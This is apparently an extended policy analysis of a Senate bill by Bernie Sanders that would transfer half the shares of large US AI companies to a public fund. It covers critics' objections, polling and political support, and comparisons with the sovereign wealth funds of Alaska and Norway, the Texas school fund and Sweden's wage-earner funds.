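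The American Action Forum described the bill's mechanics more accurately. It worries about competing companies sharing a single owner, and it also expects companies to use the government's place on their boards to win federal contracts and to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

### Whether investors would put in less money

Most of these critics argue that investors who expect to lose half of their gains will invest less, that companies and researchers will go abroad, and that the United States will fall behind China.

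Taking half of a company doesn't always discourage investment. Suppose Congress took half of Nvidia overnight, and everyone was certain that it would never do so again. Nvidia would still have the same engineers, designs and orders. If it then spent $100 of its own cash on a project that returned $120, the Fund would bear $50 of the cost and receive $60, and so would the private owners. They would be poorer than before Congress acted, but the project would still earn them a 20% return, so they would have the same reason to invest in it.

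Investors who expect a tax can act before it takes effect. After the First World War, several European governments considered one-time taxes on private wealth, known as capital levies. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen found that such levies mostly failed, largely because long debates gave owners time to move their money. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, under American occupation.

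Companies would have notice of Sanders' tax before it took effect. He announced it in June 2026, both chambers of Congress would have to vote on it, and it would take effect 90 days after enactment. It would also apply to every company that crossed the $200 million threshold in later years, so anyone funding a start-up in 2030 would already know about it.

That matters most to investors who expect a few successes to pay for many failures. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups. Nineteen fail, and the investor's stake in the other grows to $40 million, twice the total invested. If that company has to give the Fund a 50% stake, the investor's stake is worth only $20 million, and the investor merely breaks even after taking a large risk. The Fund would take half of the successful company without sharing the losses on the other nineteen. An ordinary tax on investment gains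 lets investors subtract their losses.

Studies of past tax changes support part of the critics' argument. In 2003, Congress cut the top tax rate on company dividends from 38.6% to 15%. The economist Danny Yagan compared companies that benefited with similar ones that did not, and found no difference in how much they invested. But a 2017 law cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and let companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately, and Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick estimated that it raised corporate investment by about 11%.

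Neither study covers a tax as large as Sanders', but they suggest that its effect would depend on where a company gets its money. Nvidia pays for most of its projects out of profits, so it might cut investment very little. OpenAI, Anthropic and younger companies depend on selling new shares, and under the bill their existing owners would lose 50 cents for every dollar raised. These companies would probably invest less or borrow more.

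R Street makes a better point about the required split of AI and non-AI businesses. Google can pay for its AI out of advertising profits, and the split would end that. Alphabet could not own part of the new AI company, although the bill wouldn't stop it from lending the company money. The AI company would have Google's huge data center costs without its advertising income, and the tax would also make selling shares more expensive. This objection holds even after correcting R Street's mistake about gross receipts.

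### Start-ups and the $200 million line

One more sale could halve the value of the private owners' stake in a growing AI company. Suppose investors value the company at ten times its yearly receipts. With $199 million in receipts, it would be worth about $2 billion, all of it belonging to the private owners. With $201 million, it would be worth slightly more, but they would keep only about $1 billion. Receipts would have to reach about $400 million before the owners' share was worth $2 billion again, which would take almost three years at 30% annual growth.

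AI start-ups can reach the $200 million threshold while they are still small. Mayfield's *The New Math of Company Building with Garry Tan* (2025) reports the view of Tan, who runs the early-stage investor Y Combinator, that such companies were reaching $50 million in yearly revenue with 15 to 20 people. At that ratio, a company would reach $200 million with 60 to 80 employees. Tan also predicted that within two or three years, companies would go from nothing to $100 million in a single year with ten people. He was speaking seven months before Sanders proposed the tax, but his figures support the objection that it would affect young companies as well as giants.

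Many of these start-ups build on models that OpenAI or Anthropic trained, and it isn't clear that the bill would cover these companies. A start-up that trains its own large model or builds warehouse robots has more reason to worry.

An AI company could respond by stopping its growth, for example by turning away customers near the end of the year. French companies face extra labor rules once they have 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of companies just below that size. Few founders would hold back growth for long if they expected to reach billions in sales, but many companies never get that far.

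Founders could also sell early. If a start-up with $150 million in receipts sold itself to a large AI company for cash, its founders would keep the whole price. The buyer would owe the Fund no new shares for the purchase if it absorbed the start-up, but a start-up kept as a subsidiary might owe half of its own shares. The bill could therefore encourage the largest companies to buy their challengers, although the Fund's directors, who must promote fair competition, might object.

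Some companies could stay below the $200 million threshold by changing who collects the money. Suppose a company charges its customers $210 million and pays $150 million to the cloud provider that runs its software. If the customers paid the provider directly, the company's receipts would fall to $60 million, but its profit would stay the same. Congress could weaken all of these incentives by raising the rate gradually, for example from 1% of the shares at $200 million to 50% at $5 billion.

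### Moving abroad and falling behind China

Phillip Magness, an economist at the free-market Independent Institute, told The Center Square that the tax "could trigger offshoring" because the technology industry is highly mobile. He added that legislators almost always overestimate how much a new tax will raise, and that this one would lower the valuations behind Sanders' estimate.

The bill would make it hard for an existing American developer to avoid giving up shares by merging with a foreign company, because the merged company would usually still count as American. The data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana would also stay there even if Anthropic changed its legal address. But the rules on moving abroad don't apply to founders who incorporate in another country from the start, and the federal government would struggle to collect shares from them. Magness' warning therefore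 applies more to future companies than to OpenAI.

People can move more easily than data centers, and the Examiner suggested on 9 June that top talent "might well flee". Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva studied how income taxes affected where the top 1% of inventors lived in eight rich countries. Their results imply that when after-tax income in a country falls by 10%, the number of top inventors there falls by about 10% among foreigners but only about 0.3% among locals. American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the risk is real. But a researcher could avoid the equity tax without leaving the country by joining a smaller American company or taking more pay in cash.

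Even a large loss of investment would not put China ahead quickly. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and the tax would not move their chips. Companies and researchers who left might also move to Canada or Britain rather than China, which would weaken the United States without strengthening China.

China could still gain if American companies couldn't pay for the next generation of data centers. R Street notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are already cutting prices, partly to compete with cheaper Chinese models. Lower prices leave them less profit to invest, so they need more outside money, which the tax would make more expensive. The danger is plausible, but its size depends on how much a tax like this one would reduce investment, and no one has good evidence on that.

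R Street also finds it strange that Sanders expects $7 trillion from the AI industry while seeking to halt construction of its data centers. Sanders could reply that his moratorium would end once Congress passed certain safeguards. But the public payment would grow only if the companies did, and he also says he wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. If the tax reduced investment, it would cause some of the delay he wants but raise less money.

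### Whether the government would let AI companies fail

The Examiner's article of 9 June suggested that some AI executives might welcome a public stake, because taxpayers would then have to support their companies if things went wrong. In a later Examiner article, published after the bill's text, Kimball argued that the government would favor the companies it owned "at the taxpayer’s expense". Fortune (2026) called stakes in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer", but added that Sanders' plan would at least collect the shares before the companies spent more cash.

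The bill's no-bailout clause addresses only part of this objection. It would stop the Fund from helping a failing company, but Congress could still do so with other money. R Street compares the clause to the disclaimer on the debt of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which said the United States did not guarantee that debt. Their federal regulator still took control of both companies in 2008, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

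Lenders might therefore expect a rescue even if the law ruled one out. R Street warns that they would then watch the companies less carefully and let managers take bigger risks, exposing taxpayers to the losses. Economists call this moral hazard. Under Sanders' bill, private owners would at least have less to gain from such risks, because half of any profit would belong to the Fund.

A government that owns shares in a company is more tempted to rescue it, but may not do so. Governments also rescue companies in which they own nothing, as the US did with banks and car companies in 2008. Sweden and Denmark each owned about a fifth of the airline SAS when it ran short of money in 2022. Sweden refused to put in new cash and lost its shares in the restructuring, while Denmark invested again. Critics of the US government's stake in Intel, whom Avi-Yonah quotes, were more careful than Kimball, warning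 of "a reluctance to let bad companies fail".

R Street adds that a president would want large public payments before an election and might push companies to make short-sighted decisions to produce them. The bill would create that temptation because its ceiling on payments would rise with share prices, although R Street wrongly describes the payment as a set amount.

### Trump's stakes and political control

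Cato aimed its main argument at Republicans. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) argued on 2 June that Republicans had already accepted the principle behind Sanders' plan by tolerating President Trump's stakes in more than 20 companies. Democrats could cite those stakes to justify owning part of any industry they considered too important for the market. DeHaven wants Congress to reject Sanders' fund and undo Trump's stakes.

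Sanders favored public ownership before Trump began taking government stakes in companies. DeHaven recalls that in 2022, Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren tried to make chip companies that took federal subsidies give the government shares or similar rights, but their amendment failed. Trump's stakes have mainly made it harder for Republicans to object to Sanders' bill. They can still point out that Trump's administration usually negotiated its stakes, whereas Sanders would take shares by law and pay nothing. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that negotiated deals are voluntary when the government also controls contracts and permits.

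Republican opinion seems to have softened, though none of the three men cited here endorsed a 50% stake. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, opposed the bill but acknowledged that it appealed even to conservatives. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* quotes Trump as saying of Sanders and economics that "we have certain things that aren’t that far apart". Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supported giving Americans a stake in AI companies and preferred that to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*.

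Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that the government would pick winners too early, as it might have done by investing in Yahoo or MySpace. Under Sanders' bill, the government would take half of every company above the threshold, so it wouldn't choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. But it would own no stake in a small company about to overtake them, and would have a reason to protect the larger ones.

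Their most distinctive concern is that the government could influence what chatbots say or get access to users' data. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds a company if the government created it for public purposes and permanently appoints most of its directors. OpenAI would probably not meet that test, so it could restrict speech in ways a government agency could not. The Commission would be a federal agency, and users could sue if it pressed a company to suppress criticism, but they might never learn of the pressure. The bill also has no specific rule against the Fund's directors passing users' data to other agencies.

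The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026) gave the fullest reply to such fears. It argues that private ownership has not protected companies from Trump, who, by its account, shut down Anthropic's Fable model even though the government owned no shares in the company. It also says the critics contradict each other, since some expect a government owner to regulate too little and others expect it to interfere too much.

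The Fable example is a fair answer to the claim that private companies are safe from political pressure, but it doesn't show that holding half the votes would add nothing to a president's power. The supposed contradiction is also weaker than it looks, because a government could both relax a costly safety rule to protect the value of its shares and press a company to hire officials' friends.

Both sides cite existing public companies. The Examiner points to Amtrak, which lost nearly $600 million last year, and the think tank points to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a profitable federal power company. Congress expects Amtrak to run trains that no private company would, so its losses are weak evidence of how half-public AI companies would perform.

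### Who supports the bill

The bill's most committed public defenders have been academics and writers. Bearer-Friend and Polcz defended it partly because a tax on AI companies' shares would be "highly redistributive". People's Policy Project values the control that comes with shares, since an owner can act at once while a new regulation may take years. It expects the tax to transfer more than $1 trillion of stock from Anthropic, OpenAI and a Gemini business separated from Google. That is far less than Sanders' $7 trillion figure because it leaves out the chipmakers and data center companies that the bill covers.

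Some people who worry about AI safety also see advantages in the bill. *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if people feared corporate domination less, they might pay more attention to the risk of human extinction. It calls the conflict-of-interest objection very weak, because the economy already depends heavily on AI companies.

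The left is divided over the bill. Dustin Guastella defended it, and Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replied that employers use AI to make labor cheaper and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter this. Baker, an earlier critic on the left, objected to giving Trump more power. Schneier would rather tax the energy that AI companies use and build public AI.

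The bill has little organized support. A petition on MoveOn's website, *Tell Congress*, asks Congress to pass it and gathered 100 signatures in its first hour or so on 24 June. Anyone can post a petition there, and MoveOn says it does not necessarily endorse them. Sanders' office named no union, cosponsor or other endorser when it announced the bill, and no union appears to have backed it publicly since, even though the bill reserves a seat on the Commission for labor.

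Democratic politicians have shown more interest in the problem than in Sanders' solution. Warren called for taxes on AI in a Time article of 27 May, before Sanders announced his plan, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies in May to study responses to job losses from AI, including giving residents ownership stakes in companies or funds. Neither step amounts to support for a 50% stake.

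The bill's findings claim that "industry leaders support" an AI sovereign wealth fund, which overstates the evidence in the U.S. Senate text. The text quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favor of public funds, but neither quotation mentions a 50% tax, and Altman had told Sanders that he could not support a stake that large. It also quotes Elon Musk, but he was calling for a universal income paid by federal checks to address unemployment caused by AI, and he did not mention a fund. The AI companies that The Center Square contacted did not answer its questions about the bill.

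Schneier on Security argues that AI billionaires who are interested in smaller public stakes expect to get back more than they give up, through government policies that protect the public's investment. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, seemed to see a threat instead, and warned other executives that momentum was with "people who want to nationalize" the leading AI developers.

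### What Americans told pollsters

The polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about AI on 18 and 19 June, just as Sanders introduced the bill. It split them at random into two groups for the question about his plan. One group read that Sanders had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other read the same sentence with "a Senator" in place of his name. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results:

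| | Told that Sanders proposed it | Told only of "a Senator" |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 841 | 849 |
| Strongly support | 24% | 21% |
| Somewhat support | 40% | 48% |
| Total support | 64% | 69% |

Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported the higher figure for the whole sample, although only half of the respondents answered that version of the question. Schena likewise wrote that about seven in ten Americans supported the idea. The five-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance, because the full sample's 2.8-point margin of error implies a margin of nearly six points when comparing the two halves.

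Sanders' name may matter more to Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans supported the plan without his name and 48% with it. Even 48% is high for a proposal to take half of an industry.

The question probably overstates how popular the plan would be after a public debate. It didn't mention government votes, board seats or the cost to retirement savers, and it didn't let people say they were unsure. When other questions in the same survey offered that option, between 33% and 56% chose it. The question also left out the public payment of about $1,000, and mentioning it might have increased support.

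Of the respondents, 25% were very concerned that the United States would fall behind China, as critics warned, compared with 47% who were very concerned about job losses. Regulation was more popular than ownership. Some 81% wanted the government to be able to block risky AI systems, and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

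## Compared with public funds in Alaska, Norway and Sweden

In his June speech, Sanders cited the sovereign wealth funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents for his plan. The U.S. Senate text adds a Texas school fund and says that countries run such funds "to ensure working families benefit" from public wealth, though that description fits the funds of the Gulf monarchies less well.

The Alaskan and Norwegian funds have lasted for decades, but neither got its assets by taking shares from private owners. In the 1970s, Sweden's unions proposed a plan much closer to Sanders', but Sweden never carried it out, and Sanders doesn't cite it.

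### Alaska's oil savings

Alaska owns the land under Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field, so companies that pump oil there pay the state a royalty. Legislators soon spent the state's first big oil windfall of nearly $900 million, according to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution, by about two to one, to save at least 25% of mineral royalties and similar income in a permanent fund. A later law raised the share to 50% for leases issued after 1979.

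The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $89.3 billion on 30 April 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. It no longer depends much on oil. New oil revenue equaled 12.2% of the fund's value in 1982 but 0.6% in 2016. The rest of its growth came from investments in shares, bonds, real estate, infrastructure and private companies around the world.

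The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fact or Myth* (2026) warns that even the S&P 500 would be too narrow an investment, because the index consists mostly of large American companies in a few industries and would expose the fund to downturns in those industries. Sanders' Fund would hold only AI companies and could not diversify unless the Commission sold shares.

The governor appoints the six trustees who oversee Alaska's fund. Two head state departments. The other four serve staggered four-year terms, must have wide experience in finance or business, and can lose their seats only for cause, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025). State law requires the trustees to keep the savings safe while earning the highest total return, so they have no mandate to use the fund's votes for other purposes. Sanders' bill reserves one of the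 Commission's seven seats for someone who has managed a large fund, and the bill's five goals don't include a high return.

### How Alaska sets the yearly payment

Since 1982 Alaska has sent equal yearly payments, called Permanent Fund dividends, to adults and children. According to the bill's U.S. Senate summary, "every Alaskan" received $1,000 in 2025, but residents must apply, must have lived in the state for a year, and can lose a payment because of a felony conviction. In 2024 the state paid about 624,000 people out of a population of 741,000, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

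Alaska sets the payment in two steps. First, it limits withdrawals from the fund to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the year that began in July 2026, that average was $79.9 billion, so the limit was about $4 billion. Legislators know the limit well before they write the budget, and one bad year on the stock market lowers it only a little. Sanders' bill uses a one-year average, which would not be known as early and would fall more after a bad year.

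The legislature then divides the money between personal payments and public services. This second step has mattered far more in recent years:

| Year | Regular payment | Added energy relief | Total | Regular payments as a share of the money withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 | 50% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None | $1,312 | 25% |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 | 25% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None | $1,000 | About 16% |
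| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 | About 15% |

The shares for 2022 to 2024 come from Legislative Finance's *PFD Payment/Person, FY19-25* (2025), and those for the last two years assume about 600,000 recipients. The 2026 amount comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The bill's findings give the totals for 2022 and 2024 but leave out the fact that they include energy relief. The 2024 relief came from higher oil revenue, not the fund's investments, as the Wrangell Sentinel's *Annual payment to Alaskans $1,702; direct deposit starts Oct. 3* (2024) explains.

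Between 2022 and 2023 the total payment fell by 60%, although the state's withdrawal from the fund rose slightly, from $3.4 billion to $3.5 billion. The payment fell because legislators halved the share that went to residents and paid no energy relief.

Until 2016 a formula in state law set the payment at roughly a tenth of the fund's average returns over five years. That year Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half of the money, which left residents with $1,022 each. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former politicians sued, and the state supreme court unanimously ruled against them, the Anchorage Daily News (2017) reported. The court held that the payment "must compete for annual legislative funding" like other state programs, in a ruling quoted by infonews.ca.

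The payment has competed with state services for funding ever since. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed giving residents half of each year's withdrawal, but the legislature's budget analyst calculated that this would leave the state about $500 million short even if oil prices stayed high, according to the Juneau Empire. In 2022 legislators paid out half, plus the energy relief, at a combined cost of $2.1 billion, after what the Anchorage Daily News (2022) called a "long, drawn-out fight". The following year they adopted a state senate plan that kept three-quarters of the withdrawal for services, and the residents' share has since fallen further.

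Alaska's legislators are in a difficult position because the state has no income tax or general sales tax, and its fund supplies well over half of the revenue they can freely spend. Congress has other revenue but also a large deficit, and it too could spend most of the Fund's payout on services. If Congress gave people 15% of the payout, the share Alaska gave in 2026, each American would receive about $150 instead of $1,023.

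Alaska's fund is also much larger relative to the population. It holds about $120,000 for each resident, while Sanders' Fund would hold about $20,000 by his estimate. If none of the money went to services, Alaska could pay each recipient more than $6,000 a year and Sanders' Fund could pay $1,000.

### What the payments did to work

The main study of whether the payments discourage work is by Damon Jones of the University of Chicago and Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania. Nearly every Alaskan got the money, so they couldn't compare recipients with other Alaskans. Instead, they compared Alaska from 1982 to 2014 with a "synthetic Alaska", a combination of data from other states that resembled the real one between 1977 and 1981, before the payments began. For employment, the mix consisted of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota.

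Employment was almost the same in the real and synthetic Alaska. About 64% of Alaskans aged 16 and over had jobs before the payments, and afterwards the rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher in the real Alaska. To test whether chance could produce such a gap, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison 1,836 times for other states and starting years. About 94% of those comparisons gave a larger gap.

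The share of Alaskans with part-time jobs did rise, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Only 2% of the comparisons produced a change as large. Most of the increase seems to have been among married women. Some people probably cut their hours, while others may have taken part-time jobs instead of not working at all. The study can't separate the two.

Jones and Marinescu suspect that two effects on employment canceled out. Research on lottery winners implies that payments of this size should reduce the employment rate by about 1.7 points, because people with more money can afford to work less. But Alaskans also spend the money in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more staff. Earlier studies of local spending suggest that this adds about one point. Consistent with this, the payments appeared to reduce work in industries that sell outside the state but had little effect in those that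 serve local customers.

The study is good evidence against a collapse in employment, but it doesn't rule out a moderate rise or fall. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 3.3. The study also had only five years of data for matching Alaska to other states, from a period when an oil boom made Alaska's economy unusual.

The average Alaskan family received about $3,900 a year, close to the $4,100 that Sanders' plan would ideally pay a family of four. But Alaska's fund earns most of its money outside the state, so the payments bring in spending that Alaska wouldn't otherwise have. Sanders' payments would come largely from American companies, which would have less to invest or to pay their American shareholders. The boost to hiring could therefore be weaker than in Alaska, and the effect on employment closer to what the lottery research predicts.

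Most Alaskans think the payments don't affect their willingness to work. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55% said there was no effect, 21% said there was a positive one and 16% a negative one. Twice as many respondents said the payments had made a large difference to their lives as said they had made no difference.

### Norway's fund

Norway's state owns the oil and gas under its waters. It collects money from them in several ways, including a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, direct shares in oil fields and a 67% stake in Equinor, the largest producer. Since 1996 it has put this revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, which a branch of the central bank manages.

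Norway's fund was worth about $2.2 trillion at the end of 2025, or almost $400,000 for each Norwegian. About 71% of it was in shares and most of the rest in bonds. It invests only abroad, to protect the mainland economy, according to *Norges Bank Investment Management*, an investor profile. Spending or investing all the oil money at home would drive up wages and the currency and make other Norwegian exports harder to sell. Investing abroad also keeps politicians from using the fund to favor or rescue Norwegian companies.

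In June 2026 Norway's fund owned shares in about 7,100 companies and held an average of 1.5% of every listed company in the world. It is not allowed to own more than 10% of any listed company except in real estate, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*. The Finance Ministry sets the fund's strategy and limits how far its holdings can depart from a broad market index. The fund's managers must seek the highest possible long-term return within those rules.

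Norway's fund votes at all shareholder meetings, publishes what it expects of companies on governance and sustainability, and refuses to invest in some kinds of business. But Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) describes its influence as that of "a minority shareholder". In November 2025, for example, it voted against a pay package for Musk at Tesla that could be worth $1 trillion. It could have blocked the package with half of the votes, but more than 75% were cast in favor.

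Even such small stakes can make it hard to pursue public goals and profit together. The same month, Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of the largest American technology companies, which had earned it a lot of money. Sanders' Commission would face the same choice between public goals and profit, but with far more of its wealth at risk, since it would own only stakes in AI companies.

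Norway's government spends money from its fund through the national budget instead of sending people checks. It may spend about 3% of the fund's value in a normal year, and more in a recession. The 3% comes to roughly $12,000 a person in public services. The government expects the fund to earn 3% a year after inflation, so spending that much should preserve the fund's purchasing power. The guideline was 4% until 2017, when the government lowered it because it expected smaller returns. Sanders hasn't published an estimate of returns after inflation to support his 5%, and nobody has a reliable one for a fund made up entirely of AI shares.

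Norway's oil tax supports Sanders' case better than its fund does. The tax takes 78% of profits, a larger share than his bill would take, yet companies have kept drilling. In 1975, after oil prices had jumped, Norway added a special tax on oil profits and applied it to companies that had already invested. This weakens the claim that a government can never raise its share after private investors have taken the risk.

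Norway's oil tax is higher than the 50% stake in Sanders' bill but discourages new projects less, because companies can deduct their investments from the tax and get part of their losses refunded. The state in effect pays most of the cost of a new field. Under Sanders' bill, the Fund would put in no money when a company sold shares to build a data center, but it would still receive half of the new shares.

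The bill would reduce the value of the two funds that Sanders admires. If Norway's fund owns 1.5% of Nvidia, its average stake in a company, that holding is worth about $75 billion when Nvidia is valued at $5 trillion. The equity tax would halve that. Alaska's fund would also lose money on its American technology shares.

### The Texas school fund

The bill's seventh finding wrongly dates the "Texas Permanent Fund" to 1845, the year Texas joined the United States. The state legislature created the Permanent School Fund in 1854, with $2 million from a federal payment for land the state had given up. The drafters may have swapped two digits. Texas later added public land to the fund, and some of it turned out to contain oil and gas, so this fund also grew from property the state already owned.

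According to the same finding, the fund distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–2027 school year. Texas budgets two years at a time, and the figure almost certainly covers both. Distributing $5 billion in one year would take close to a tenth of the fund, well above what the state constitution allows. The fund makes no payments to individual residents.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

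In 1975, Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, Sweden's main federation of blue-collar unions, proposed that companies give part of their profits to workers as new shares. LO adopted the plan the next year. The plan responded to a problem with the unions' wage policy. The unions negotiated similar pay for similar work across the country, so workers at a very profitable company such as Volvo asked for less than it could have paid. This restraint helped the economy, but it also made Volvo's shareholders richer.

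Under Meidner's plan, each company above a certain size would issue new shares worth 20% of its yearly profit to union-controlled funds. The money would stay in the company, as it would under Sanders' bill. Workers could not sell the shares or receive personal payments from them. The funds would use their dividends to buy more shares and to pay for training and expert advice, so that employees could take part in running the business.

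Suppose a company was worth 100 million kronor and made a profit of 10 million a year. It would issue shares worth 2 million, so the funds would gain about 2% of the company in the first year. If profits stayed at that rate, the funds would own half after about 35 years. At twice that rate, it would take less than 20 years, while a company that made no profit would issue no shares.

Sanders' bill would give the public a 50% stake in about 90 days, even in companies that had never made a profit. Meidner's plan covered most of Swedish industry and set no upper limit on the funds' ownership. The funds would eventually have owned nearly all of the largest companies, whereas Sanders would leave half of each company in private hands. Meidner would have given control to unions, while Sanders would give it to presidential appointees, with one seat for labor.

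The plan frightened business owners and many voters. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost the 1976 election after 44 years in power, though a dispute over nuclear energy probably hurt them as well. They returned to government in 1982 with a much weaker version of the plan. In October 1983 at least 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm, in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. During the parliamentary debate on the government's bill, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude poem about the funds at his desk.

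The law parliament passed that December dropped the compulsory share issues. The government collected a cash tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and five regional funds used the money to buy listed shares at market prices. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. Each had to pay the state pension system a return of 3% a year after inflation. Local unions could ask to cast half the votes attached to a fund's shares, but the funds mostly behaved like ordinary investors.

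The funds stopped receiving new money after 1990, when they owned only a few percent of the Swedish stock market. A center-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished them the following year. It put much of their roughly 22 billion kronor into new foundations that still finance scientific research, rather than returning the money to the companies.

Supporters and opponents both tend to claim too much from this history. The Stockholm stock market rose several-fold in the 1980s, so the funds clearly didn't ruin Swedish business. But a small fund that buys shares at market prices gives little idea of how investors would react to losing half of a company without payment. Sweden never tried Meidner's share levy because it didn't win enough political support, so opponents can't cite Sweden as proof that such a levy fails in practice.

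### What the precedents can tell Congress

| Fund | Source of its assets | Stake in each company | Purpose of its votes | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | State oil royalties | Generally small | Financial return | Up to 5% of a five-year average, for services and personal payments |
| Norway | State oil and gas revenue | 1.5% on average, 10% at most | Long-term return | About 3%, for the national budget |
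| Meidner's plan | New shares worth 20% of each year's profit | Rising, with no limit | Workers' influence | Company dividends, for training, advice and more shares |
| Swedish funds, 1984–1991 | Taxes on profits and payrolls | Up to 8% of the votes for each fund | Mainly financial return | 3% after inflation, for state pensions |
| Sanders' bill | New shares equal to half of each company | At least 50% | Five public goals | Up to 5% of a one-year average, for services and personal payments |

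The difference critics mention most is where the money comes from. *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports the Cato Institute's objection that Norway and Alaska drew on resources their governments already owned. This is correct. Oil companies that bid for leases in Alaska also know that they will owe royalties, whereas people who bought Anthropic shares in 2025 had no warning that the government might claim a stake.

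Alaska and Norway also reduced their risk by creating funds, because they exchanged wealth from oil, whose price swings wildly, for thousands of investments. Sanders' Fund would concentrate risk in AI companies. If the eight big technology companies that make up over 40% of the S&P 500 lost half their value, Norway's fund would lose about 8%, assuming its American shares roughly match that index, while Sanders' Fund would lose close to half.

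A defender could answer that the concentration is deliberate because AI shares would act as a kind of insurance for workers whom AI replaces. That is a reasonable argument for holding AI shares, but a weaker one for holding nothing else. The Commission could follow Alaska's example by selling some shares each year and buying other investments, but it would lose some of its votes.

Neither of the funds Sanders cites can show how a government would behave as half owner, because Norway's caps its stakes and Alaska's invests for financial return. Norway's ownership of Equinor is a better example. The state has always held a majority, and the company has remained profitable and internationally competitive. But Norway founded the company, as Statoil, in 1972 and sold a minority of the shares to investors in 2001. It also keeps serving politicians off the board and generally leaves business decisions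 to the directors, whereas Sanders wants the Fund's representatives to step in when a company's decisions harm the public.

The precedents help Sanders most on whether public ownership can last. Alaska's and Norway's funds have survived many changes of government, and Alaska's has made yearly payments since 1982 without an evident fall in employment. Those payments help explain why Alaska's fund has lasted, since closing it would take money from almost every voter. Sweden's funds lacked that protection because they paid nothing directly to individuals.

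Sanders' plan includes personal payments, which could give it the same protection. But Alaska's voters approved their fund by a wide margin, while his would probably begin as Sweden's did, with one side of politics passing it over the other's fierce opposition. A later Congress could then abolish the fund before many people relied on the checks. The first checks might be small or late because AI companies pay so little to their shareholders.

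## Other proposals for a public share in AI companies

Others suggested before Sanders that the public should own part of the AI industry. Sam Altman offered the Trump administration shares in OpenAI in 2025, and several rival plans were circulating by the summer of 2026. They differ on whether companies could refuse, how much they would give up, whether the government's shares would carry votes, and who would get the money. The rival plans would give the public far less than the 50% stake in Sanders' bill.

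### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk proposed

Altman first had in mind a cross between Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, a person familiar with the talks told Semafor. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as investment accounts for children under 18. The Treasury puts $1,000 into one for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and parents and employers can add money.

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a paper published in April 2026. According to The Financial Express, the fund would invest in AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. The paper left policymakers and AI companies to decide together how to finance it. Futurism objected that the fund would tie the public's welfare to the tech industry's booms and busts, which is equally true of Sanders' Fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that presents the paper, offers the paper's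 ideas as a way to "kick-start" a conversation.

Anthropic has been more guarded. It included sovereign wealth funds in a list of ideas for a future with dramatic job losses, but said the proposals "don't necessarily represent" its own positions. In June it published a fuller framework with three levels of response, for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level. According to Fortune (2026), the highest level includes wealth funds, equity sharing and a basic income. At 5%, not far above the 4.3% rate at the time, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would open existing capital accounts to more people and let them hold more kinds of investment. The company is also exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector.

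The bill's tenth finding cites OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund that would give Americans "a seat at the table". The finding is most accurate about OpenAI, which did propose a national fund for every citizen. But the quoted passage describes "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", which means a share of the money without a seat on company boards.

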